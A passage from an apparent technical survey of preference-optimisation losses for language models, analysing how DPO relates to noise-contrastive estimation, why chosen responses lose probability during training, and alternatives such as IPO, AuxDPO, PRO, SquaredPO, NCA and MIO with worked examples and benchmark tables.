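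This result is compatible with Dumoulin and colleagues' theorem because the two make different assumptions about the policy. Xu and colleagues assume that the policy class can express the true reward when π_ref is the model that wrote the responses, but it may not be able to when π_ref is a different model. An unrestricted policy can always learn the right reward. It then reweights the wrong reference model by that reward, and the resulting error shrinks as β falls. If the reference model in our example wrongly gave B 80% and A and C 10% each, C would end up with 19% instead of 57% when β is 1, but with 99.2% instead of 99.9% when β is 0.1. A persistent loss of reward therefore requires a fixed β or a policy that can't compensate for the error. The second case is a concern because real language models have limited capacity.

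DRPO (doubly robust preference optimisation) estimates how often the policy's responses would beat the reference model's. It predicts the win rates with a separate preference model, then corrects the prediction using the recorded labels, weighted by π_θ / π_ref. Only one of the two models needs to be correct, because the correction averages zero if the preference model is right and removes the preference model's bias if the reference model is right.

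Xu and colleagues checked this on film reviews, where they knew the policy's true win rate was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The estimate improved with more data except when they replaced both, in which case it barely changed beyond 800 pairs.

They also trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reference model trained on only a filtered part of the data. With GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO's summaries beat those of seven DPO variants, with win rates ranging from 57.5% against ORPO to 98.5% against IPO. ORPO uses no reference model, so its better result fits the theory, but CPO uses none either and lost 90% of the time. Unlike these methods, DRPO also trains on fresh responses from the policy and uses a separate preference model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage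 comes from handling the wrong reference model.

### Responses that no pair contains

Dumoulin and colleagues' theorem requires that the pairs cover every response. If our dataset compares only A with B, the loss fixes the gap between their implicit rewards, but the policy could give C a probability of 1% or 99% without changing the loss. Comparing B with C as well would be enough to constrain C, because differences between Bradley–Terry rewards add up along a chain of comparisons. But no dataset can link all possible texts.

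NCE also requires the noise to cover the data. The standard derivation of DPO has the same requirement, although it is easy to overlook there. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* points out that DPO's original argument depends on assumptions about coverage that nobody had formalised. In RLHF, the KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it applies to any response the policy might produce. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that we can also derive the DPO loss from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The loss itself does not keep the policy close to the reference model on other responses.

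Collecting new pairs from the current policy during training helps because it adds the policy's own likely responses to the data. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), earlier work proved that such online versions of DPO need milder coverage conditions. This may partly explain why the Apertus developers got better results from online DPO.

Even good coverage is not enough if the policy has limited capacity. In the counterexample by Gopalan and colleagues, the starting policy is uniform, so coverage is as good as it can be, but DPO still lowers the average reward. Two-stage RLHF with the same restricted policy would have raised it, provided the reward model was accurate.

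Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a number δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset and trains these numbers together with the policy. The numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a restriction, they could absorb the whole reward, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore keeps the average of δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y | x) close to zero. This average is the direction in which RLHF would first move the policy if δ were the reward, so when it is zero, δ doesn't affect what RLHF would do near the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution when β is large.

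The AuxDPO experiments used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Afterward, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The theory may not explain all of AuxDPO's gain, because its two free numbers per pair also let the loss fit a wrong label without changing the policy.

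### One label for each pair

When all the labels for a pair agree, as with the 300 labellers who all choose B, no finite gap between the pair's implicit rewards is best. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so this applies to nearly every pair.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed DPO for a policy that can set the probability of each response separately. If no response appears in more than one pair, minimising the DPO loss drives the implicit reward gap to infinity in every pair, for any β above zero. A policy is optimal as long as it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response a probability above zero, so it can put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

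A larger β does not prevent this. The loss on a pair falls to 0.007 when the implicit rewards differ by 5, which requires the log density ratios to differ by 50 when β is 0.1 and by 5 when β is 1. So β affects how far the policy has to move to reach a given loss, but the loss can always fall further. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reference model does not prevent it either. With one label per pair, the minimisers of the DPO loss do not depend on π_ref, because an infinite gap outweighs any finite difference in the reference probabilities.

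Language models have some protection because they can't set every probability separately. Similar pairs share parameters, so if their labels conflict, training leads to a compromise, much as it would with repeated labels for one pair. This protection is limited, because models with billions of parameters can memorise tens of thousands of labels.

Any logistic regression that can separate the two classes perfectly has an infinite optimum, so the problem is not specific to NCE or DPO. An explicit reward model with enough capacity would also diverge on such data. In RLHF, though, developers can regularise the reward model or stop training it while its outputs are still moderate, and the KL penalty then works as intended. DPO has no second stage in which a penalty could limit the policy.

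An early remedy was identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

[log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β)]²

Each pair now has a finite target for the gap between its log density ratios. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, and a larger gap raises the loss. However, IPO no longer estimates the Bradley–Terry reward. When both responses come from the reference model, IPO's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(p̄/β), where p̄ is again the average chance of beating a reference response. In the three-response example with β at 1, this gives C a probability of 39%, compared with 57% under t. IPO also depends more on the source of the responses than DPO does, because p̄ is an average over that source.

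Fisch and colleagues instead train an explicit reward model r on the pairs and then fit the policy to its scores. For any two responses, they minimise

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − (r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))]²

The reward model's scores are finite, so the training targets are too. If the training pairs cover all responses, the optimal policy is the same as in RLHF with that reward model, whether or not the reward follows the Bradley–Terry model. The loss needs no preference labels, so the pairs can come from any source. A more conservative version uses several reward models and adds a penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), that discourages the policy from giving very low probability to responses the reference model is likely to produce.

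Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries with a small PaLM 2 model. A reward model relabelled all the pairs and also judged the final results. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which this share ranged from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO. A combination of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, usually did best in this range. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, a single reward model worked best.

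On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no artificial bias added, the differences were small. Against the fine-tuned starting model, the five-model version won 65.8% of comparisons and DPO won 64.2%. The experiments show that distillation protects against biased data, but they are weaker evidence that infinite rewards do much harm in ordinary DPO training, where developers use validation data to choose β and a stopping point.

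### Labellers who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assigns one reward to each response, as if a single person had made all the choices. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated choices made by two people, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, they picked one of the two people at random, with probabilities of 40% and 60%, and recorded the choice but not who made it. The model trained on these choices produced lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes.

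Suppose half the labellers rank iced coffee above lukewarm and lukewarm above hot, and the other half rank them in reverse. All three pairwise comparisons then tie. The Bradley–Terry model gives the three drinks equal rewards, just as it would if every labeller were indifferent, so DPO keeps the share of lukewarm coffee the same as in the reference model.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in text. They used the simulated labeller trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and a second one trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens, and corrected for the effect of length on probability. When the two labellers shared the labelling, the tuned model wrote many more sentences of medium length than either labeller would. When a single labeller's preference distribution was an even mixture of the two models, the tuned model wrote both short and long sentences, as it should.

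Exact ranking NCE would not have this problem. If each person supplied an example of the coffee they like, the chosen items would come from a mixture of two distributions, and the classifier would learn a density ratio with two peaks. The failure comes from labelling by comparison, because averaging two people's choices between fixed options does not preserve both tastes the way averaging their densities does. It affects the standard derivation and explicit reward models equally. Recording who made each choice would help. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without this information, but the same approach failed on text.

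Preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. No set of rewards can reproduce these results. If the dataset contains all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives all the responses the same reward. If comparisons of A with B dominate, the fitted order is A, C, B, and if comparisons of B with C dominate, it is B, A, C. The ranking therefore depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset, even with unlimited data and a policy of unlimited capacity.

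One response is to replace the Bradley–Terry model with a more general one that can represent cycles. Xu and colleagues tried both in DRPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the general version did best among the main methods they compared, while the Bradley–Terry version was about level with DPO. This suggests that the Bradley–Terry assumption hurts performance on human labels, though the experiment does not show whether the cause is cycles, disagreement or noise.

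### Training under constraints

The standard derivation equates DPO with RLHF by using the formula for the best of all possible policies. Actual training searches a smaller set of policies, limited by the network's architecture, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the number of training steps. Hu and colleagues prove that the two methods can have different optima under the same constraint. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a critique of the usual explanation of DPO.

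The three-response example shows the effect. Suppose again that the policy has to treat B and C alike, and that β is 1. RLHF chooses the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ t), which gives A a probability of 15.0%. DPO on labelled pairs gives A 2/13 (15.4%), and exact ranking NCE gives it 1/7 (14.3%). Without the constraint, all three methods would reach t. When the constraint puts t out of reach, their results differ because they measure the distance to t differently.

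Hu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a policy over three responses with each objective, adding the same penalty on the size of the policy's probabilities to both objectives. The two policies agreed without the penalty and moved far apart as the penalty grew. The experiment is too simple to show how large the difference would be for a language model.

DPO relies on the constraints. With one label per pair, the unconstrained optimum ignores the reference model, so developers stop training early, often after one to three passes through the data. Early stopping keeps the policy near the reference model, where it started, but invalidates the formula that links DPO to RLHF. Hu and colleagues conclude that we can't credit DPO's success to that link without reservation and should study directly how the constrained loss behaves.

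Kong and colleagues also derive the DPO loss from an estimation problem with Gaussian noise, related to methods for recovering a signal from few measurements. As Hu and colleagues remark of this derivation, nobody thinks that binary preferences are Gaussian. If such different assumptions lead to the same loss, deriving the loss from one set of assumptions, including those of NCE, is no evidence that they hold for real preference data.

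Part of the NCE reading still holds when constraints limit which policies training can reach. The DPO loss still measures how well a policy's implicit rewards predict which response in a pair won, and this does not depend on the formula for the optimal RLHF policy. But the loss measures only how well the policy works as a classifier, and the counterexample by Gopalan and colleagues shows that the best classifier within reach can be a worse policy than the one training started from.

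## Why the preferred response can lose probability, and the losses built to stop it

Developers use DPO to make chosen responses more likely, but the probability of those responses often falls during training. The loss still decreases because the probability of the rejected responses falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that it also occurs on pairs held out from training.

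### A loss that depends only on a ratio

Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which B beat A. With β = 1, the following three policies have the same DPO loss.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| First policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Second policy | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
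| Third policy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.29 |

The first policy triples the ratio of B to A, and the loss depends only on this ratio. But B's probability drops from 0.33 to 0.30, and C, which appears in no pair, gains the probability that A and B lose. Among policies with this same loss, B's probability falls whenever C's exceeds 5/9.

Comparisons that linked all three responses would determine the policy, so this kind of displacement requires both a relative loss and sparse coverage. Real preference data have sparse coverage because most prompts come with only two responses.

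Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to one part of the DPO loss. If the first response in a pair wins with probability p and the implicit rewards differ by u, the average loss is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u) = −(p − ½) u − ½ [log σ(u) + log σ(−u)]

because log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u. The first term on the right contains the label and widens the gap in favour of the usual winner. The second term contains no label. It is smallest at u = 0, so it pulls the two implicit rewards together. Applied to all pairs of possible responses, it would hold the whole policy near the reference model. DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, where it ties A to B but ties neither of them to C.

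### When the correct solution lowers the chosen response

A chosen response can also lose probability when the data are complete and the policy is exactly right. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probability 1/3 each, and their exponentiated rewards are 1, 2 and 4. B beats A two times out of three, but the reward-tilted distribution lowers B's probability to 2/7 because B's exponentiated reward is below the average of 7/3.

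A smaller β strengthens the effect. Suppose labellers compare every pair of different responses equally often, and DPO reaches its exact optimum. The average log-probability of the winners then rises by 0.06 if β is 1, but falls by 0.13 if β is 0.5 and by 3.7 if β is 0.1. It falls because the policy concentrates on C, so the winner loses probability in every comparison that A or B won. A drop in the average chosen log-probability is therefore weak evidence that training has gone wrong.

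*MaPPO* (2025) recounts a related argument by the developers of DPO. If the chosen responses are distributed like the reference model's own output, the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over them equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which can't be positive. Any departure from the reference model therefore lowers the average below zero. The assumption roughly holds when the reference model is fine-tuned on the chosen responses before DPO, which is common practice.

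*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) offers another benign explanation, as a hypothesis about complex tasks. Following varied instructions may require a policy that spreads its probability more evenly than the reference model does. Probability would then move away from the reference model's peaks, where the chosen responses often lie. This can't explain every case, since in the three-response example the winners lose probability while the policy becomes more concentrated.

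### What pushes the chosen response down

Sparse coverage allows both probabilities to fall, but it doesn't explain why they so often do during training. If every response had its own adjustable score, the chosen response would always gain probability, because a DPO step would raise its score, lower the rejected response's score by the same amount and leave all other scores unchanged. In the example, training until B is three times as likely as A would then leave B at 52% and C at 30%.

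*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) give a similar rule for one training step, under which a response gains probability if it wins more often than the current policy implies. At the start, the policy implies that every response has a 50% chance of winning, so one that has won its only comparison should gain probability.

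Language models can depart from this rule because their responses share parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The chosen response loses probability if the inner product of its gradient and the rejected response's gradient is greater than the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected one to be longer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the corresponding condition for the rejected response and concludes that the starting model strongly affects where the probability goes.

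This can happen in a model with one parameter, h. Let the scores of the tokens "Yes", "No" and "Never" be h, −h and −2h, with h starting at zero, so that all three are equally likely. Now train the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Their scores differ by h, so training raises h. When h reaches log 3, "No" is three times as likely as "Never", but its probability has fallen from 33% to 10%, while "Yes" has 87% and "Never" has 3%. Raising h makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it raises the score of "Yes" even more.

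Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts asking whether the model agreed with various statements, and ran DPO on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with one prompt at a time and one-token responses. The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Earlier papers had attributed the drop to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. None of these is necessary for the effect, since it appeared with a single training example and in models without that fine-tuning.

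For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Summing the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response gives H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one, and the score is H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖². This is the expression above with its sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability.

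To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. Two other measures of similarity, one based on the wording and one on the model's final internal vectors, did not predict the falls. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response that was longer than the chosen one, which fits the requirement that the rejected gradient be longer.

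Another explanation is an asymmetry in the loss. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected probability is larger than the one with respect to the chosen probability by a factor of π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x). Lv and colleagues argue that the push against the rejected response therefore eventually overwhelms the push in favour of the chosen one, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar argument. The derivatives are correct, but training adjusts scores rather than probabilities. The two pushes are always equal and opposite in terms of log-probabilities, and if each response has its own score, the chosen response gains probability despite the asymmetry. The asymmetry can contribute to a fall in that probability only when the responses also share parameters.

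*MaPPO* describes a further effect, squeezing, in which lowering the probability of the rejected response moves probability from almost all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model.

The evidence favours a combination of two causes. Sparse coverage leaves the probability of the chosen response undetermined, and the overlap between the chosen and rejected responses largely controls whether it rises or falls. The CHES experiment is the best support for the second cause, because selecting different pairs was enough to reverse the direction of the change.

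### When displacement does harm

The effect of displacement depends on which responses gain probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes". Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and call displacement catastrophic when the opposite answer gains probability.

They found that safety training with DPO can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when refusals are preferred in the training data. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark, and a judge model preferred refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts.

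For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much like "Never" and "No". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above where they started. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less.

This experiment used models that already refused most of the prompts. DPO often improves general instruction following despite displacement, which suggests that much of it is harmless in that setting.

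### Restoring the missing comparisons

Guo and colleagues' remedy, PRO, applies the label-free part of the loss to all responses. It merges every response outside the dataset into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This requires no extra text generation. In PRO-P, the version for preference pairs, the loss also compares each labelled response with the hyper response and treats the two as tied.

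In the three-response example, C serves as the merged response. If β is 1 and C has half the weight in the comparisons, the optimum is about 18% for A, 52% for B and 30% for C. B now rises, and its gain is finite even though it won its only comparison.

With real text, the merged response has a probability close to one under both models, so its implicit reward is almost exactly zero. Comparing a labelled response with the merged response therefore penalises implicit rewards far above or below zero. This gives PRO-P an absolute reference point that the DPO loss lacks.

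The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's human comparisons. With DPO, responses grew sharply longer during training, and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell. With PRO, length and win rate stayed nearly constant. An absolute loss, which judges each response separately, doesn't guarantee this stability. With KTO, which is an absolute loss, the average response length rose from 114 to 236 and the win rate fell by 6.6%.

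Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty itself. They write it as the sum of π_ref · f(π_θ / π_ref) over responses, where f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. The DPO loss follows from the KL penalty whether the sum covers all responses or only those in the dataset. Since t log t is smallest at t = 1/e, the restricted penalty is lowest when the dataset's responses have fallen to 37% of their reference probability. They prove that the optimum of the restricted problem is at or below this level if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. But many policies have the same DPO loss as this optimum, so the proof doesn't show that training will reach it.

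The alternative loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½ (log t)², where t = π_θ / π_ref. This function is smallest at t = 1, where the policy matches the reference model. The score of a response becomes β (log t) / t instead of β log t. If the chosen response loses probability, t shrinks, and dividing by t strengthens the pull back up. The score peaks at t = e, so the loss has a finite target for the chosen response, about 2.7 times its reference probability.

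Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. DPO's win rate against the original model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed at about 51%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but hardly improved the summaries. After one pass, the two methods performed about equally on general chat tests.

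### NCA: judging one response at a time

Binary NCE gives another way to fix the level of the implicit reward. It classifies the source of each response separately, so the partition function does not cancel as it does when two responses are compared. Huayu Chen and colleagues used it to derive a loss called NCA, a companion to InfoNCA, which they derived from ranking NCE.

Let t be the reference model tilted by exp(r/α). We draw a response from t or from the reference model with equal chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from t is

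t(y | x) / [t(y | x) + π_ref(y | x)] = σ(r(x, y)/α − log Z(x))

NCA puts the implicit reward r̂ in the place of the whole expression inside σ, including log Z(x). The loss is then the usual one for a binary classifier:

−E_t[log σ(r̂(x, y))] − E_ref[log σ(−r̂(x, y))]

Its optimum is r̂ = log(t / π_ref), without the ranking loss's free constant for each prompt.

As with InfoNCA, the practical version draws all K responses from the reference model and gives each one a soft label s_i:

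−Σ_i [s_i log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂_i)]

For a preference pair, K is 2 and α goes to zero, so the chosen response has a soft label of 1 and the rejected response has 0. This leaves the pairwise NCA loss:

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(x, y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(x, y_l))

The chosen response appears twice because it is both a sample from the tilted distribution and one of the two samples from the reference model.

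### A finite target for the chosen response

If u is the implicit reward of the chosen response, that response contributes −log σ(u) − ½ log σ(−u) to the loss. The derivative is (3/2) σ(u) − 1, which is zero when σ(u) is 2/3, so the loss is lowest at u = log 2, or about 0.69. Training raises u when it is below this value and lowers it when it is above. The implicit reward of the rejected response has no finite target, but the downward push on it weakens as it falls.

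With β at 1, a reward of log 2 means the response is twice as probable as under the reference model. With β at 0.1, it means 2^10 times as probable, and with β at 0.01, 2^100 times. A response with a reference log-probability of −45 can't reach the last target, because its log-probability would have to rise by 69 and can't exceed zero. At such settings, NCA keeps raising the chosen response's probability, much as supervised fine-tuning does.

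At the first training step, all implicit rewards are zero and the NCA gradient is exactly half the DPO gradient, so both losses move the policy in the same direction. If the chosen response's probability then falls, the two gradients diverge. Suppose the implicit rewards have reached −2 for the chosen response and −6 for the rejected one. DPO now gives a weight of only 0.02 to both raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's, because the gap between the rewards is already wide. NCA gives a weight of 0.82 to raising the chosen response's probability and 0.001 to lowering the rejected one's. The chosen response's probability can still fall early in training under NCA, but the loss then acts strongly to reverse the fall.

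### What NCA learns instead of the reward

This correction has a drawback when the labels are noisy. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and both responses come from the reference model. The pairwise NCA loss then trains a classifier to tell winners from ordinary reference responses, without using which winner beat which loser. The implicit reward that minimises the loss is log(2 p̄(x, y)), where p̄(x, y) is again the average chance that y beats a reference response.

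When β is 1, the trained policy therefore matches the distribution of winners, as it would after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the three-response example, C gets 44%, compared with 57% under DPO.

Huayu Chen and colleagues prove that NCA recovers the tilted distribution, but their proof uses the exact partition function Z(x). Estimating Z(x) from the K responses in each set changes NCA's optimum, though it doesn't change InfoNCA's if the model has unlimited capacity. The error shrinks as K grows, so it is largest for pairs.

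A second obstacle remains even with the exact partition function. At the optimum, the average of exp(r̂) over the reference model's responses must equal 1. Since r̂ is β log(π_θ / π_ref), the policy would have to be

π_θ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · (t(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^(1/β)

These values sum to one if β is 1. If β is smaller, the exponent is greater than 1, and by Jensen's inequality the values sum to more than one unless t equals the reference model. In the three-response example, with α at 1, they sum to 9/7 for β = 0.5 and to about 73 for β = 0.1. A language model's probabilities must sum to one, so here it can't reach NCA's theoretical optimum. For β = 0.5, the best available policy gives C 73%, while rescaling the ideal values to sum to one would give it 76%. DPO avoids this problem because its free constant can be chosen to make the probabilities sum to one.

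### NCA on reasoning and chat

Huayu Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the larger Mixtral-8×7B. The 7B model's training data also included UltraFeedback. They evaluated the models on eight tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

| | Before training | After DPO | After NCA |
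|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average of eight tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, average of eight tests | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, SVAMP (word problems) | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |

The probability of the chosen responses fell with DPO and rose with NCA. For Mixtral, the two methods differ mostly because DPO made the model worse, since NCA improved on the starting model by only 1.6 points. For the 7B model, most of NCA's gain comes from two sets of simple word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. On the other six tests, the average rose from 22.3 to 24.3. All the runs used a β of 0.1, so the comparison does not show how DPO would have done with a better value.

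According to the researchers, the chosen response to a reasoning problem is often the correct solution and few other responses are correct, so any probability it loses will usually go to a wrong answer. In chat, many other responses may be just as good, so lowering the chosen response's probability does less harm. Guo and colleagues' results on chat and other tasks partly fit this explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β values.

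| | DPO | NCA | PRO-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 18.4% | 17.2% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 19.8% | 13.4% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of ten) | 5.52 | 6.03 | 6.06 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 19.2 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.8 | 58.6 | 61.3 |

NCA did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but better on MT-Bench. Both are chat tests, so the type of task doesn't determine which loss is better. PRO-P kept most of the advantages of both losses, which suggests that a single loss can compare responses directly and also fix their absolute level.

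A 2025 comparison published with the MC-PO method found a larger gap in DPO's favour. When both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, NCA's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.46% and DPO's was 33.74%. NCA's optimum may help explain this, because a loss that pulls the policy towards the winners in the dataset leaves less room to improve on them. To find better responses, the policy sometimes has to lower the probability of the chosen ones.

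An absolute loss such as NCA also needs the noise density, here the reference model, in its score. When Huayu Chen and colleagues removed the reference model by replacing the implicit reward with β log π_θ, NCA's MT-bench score after training on UltraFeedback dropped from 7.52 to 5.82.

### A derivation from mutual information

Lv and colleagues arrive at a remedy from mutual information, which equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. The Donsker–Varadhan bound estimates it with a trainable scoring function T:

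I(Y; Z) ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_product[exp(T)]

The bound is exact when T is the log ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginals, plus any constant. The constant cancels between the two terms, so the bound leaves it undetermined, as ranking NCE does.

To reach DPO, Lv and colleagues first replace the product distribution with an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses. They then set T to log(π_θ / π_chosen), where π_chosen is the model that supposedly writes the chosen responses. Finally, they change T to β log(π_θ / π_ref).

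The derivation has a problem before the last change, because training the policy can't increase this mutual information. In the paper's appendix, the joint distribution is over prompts and chosen responses, and it doesn't depend on the policy. Neither does the best scoring function, which is the log density ratio of chosen responses to the mixture. The policy enters only because the researchers choose a scoring function that contains it.

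The appendix justifies the last change by assuming that π_chosen is the reference model reweighted by exp(a·r), where a is a constant, and that the policy is already optimal for the reward r. Then T equals (1 − aβ) times log(π_θ / π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. But the substitution fails in the case that would best match the intended meaning of π_chosen, where the chosen responses come from the optimal policy of RLHF. In that case a is 1/β, so the factor is zero and T does not depend on the response.

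Lv and colleagues also argue that RLHF can't give a model new reasoning abilities, because tilting the reference model can't raise a response's probability from zero. They define an ability as a non-zero probability of the correct answer. The mathematics is right, but a language model's softmax output gives every token some probability, so by this definition the base model already has every ability that can be written down. The practical question is whether training can make a one-in-a-million answer common. The argument doesn't rule this out, because a strong enough tilt can multiply the odds of a response by any factor.

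### MIO is pairwise NCA

To stop the chosen probability from falling, Lv and colleagues replace the Donsker–Varadhan bound with an estimator based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

E_joint[−log(1 + exp(−T))] − E_product[log(1 + exp(T))]

They cite its steadier gradients. In a test on pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with one negative sample, it was not consistently more accurate, but its gradients varied much less. With the same mixture and T = log(π_θ / π_ref), the estimator gives a loss that they call mutual information optimisation (MIO):

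log(1 + π_ref(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_w | x)) + ½ log(1 + π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) + ½ log(1 + π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

When β is 1, the implicit reward r̂ is log(π_θ / π_ref), so the ratio π_θ / π_ref is exp(r̂). Since log(1 + exp(−u)) = −log σ(u), the three terms become

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(x, y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r̂(x, y_l))

which is the pairwise NCA loss. In their analysis of training stability, Lv and colleagues put a factor of β in front of each log ratio, and the two losses then agree for every β. They also show that MIO pushes a chosen response up while σ(r̂) is below 2/3 and down when it is above, which is NCA's target of log 2. The match is no accident. The Jensen–Shannon estimator is the logistic loss of a classifier that separates single items from two sources, and so is binary NCE.

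This identity changes how we should read the experiments, because the paper includes NCA as a competing method. Lv and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on eight sets of mathematical, medical and reasoning problems. The table shows the results for four of these sets and the average across all eight.

| | Before | DPO | KTO | NCA | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
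| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.3 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 37.7 | 40.2 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 19.3 | 19.7 | 21.7 | 18.5 | 24.8 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 39.9 | 43.7 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| Average of all eight | 22.8 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

MIO had the best score on five of the eight tests and the second best on two. It beat NCA on all eight, including by 6.3 points on AQuA-RAT. MIO and NCA use the same loss, so the difference must come from β, the learning rate, other details of the setup or chance. The researchers tried β values of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.15 for NCA, while the original MIO loss has a β of 1. MIO's lead in average score is smaller over DPO than over NCA, so these results can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the settings.

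The training curves are more informative. The implicit reward of the chosen responses rose under MIO and fell under DPO. Huayu Chen and colleagues found the same difference between NCA and DPO. Lv and colleagues also trained a small network with four prompts and ten responses. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected probabilities collapsed together once the rejected one had become very small. This did not happen under MIO. These results amount to a second test of NCA and support the main claim made for it, that it keeps the chosen probability from falling.

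The ICML 2026 programme lists the paper as *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*. The abstract still presents MIO as a new method derived from mutual information.

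## Choosing rejected responses as noise samples

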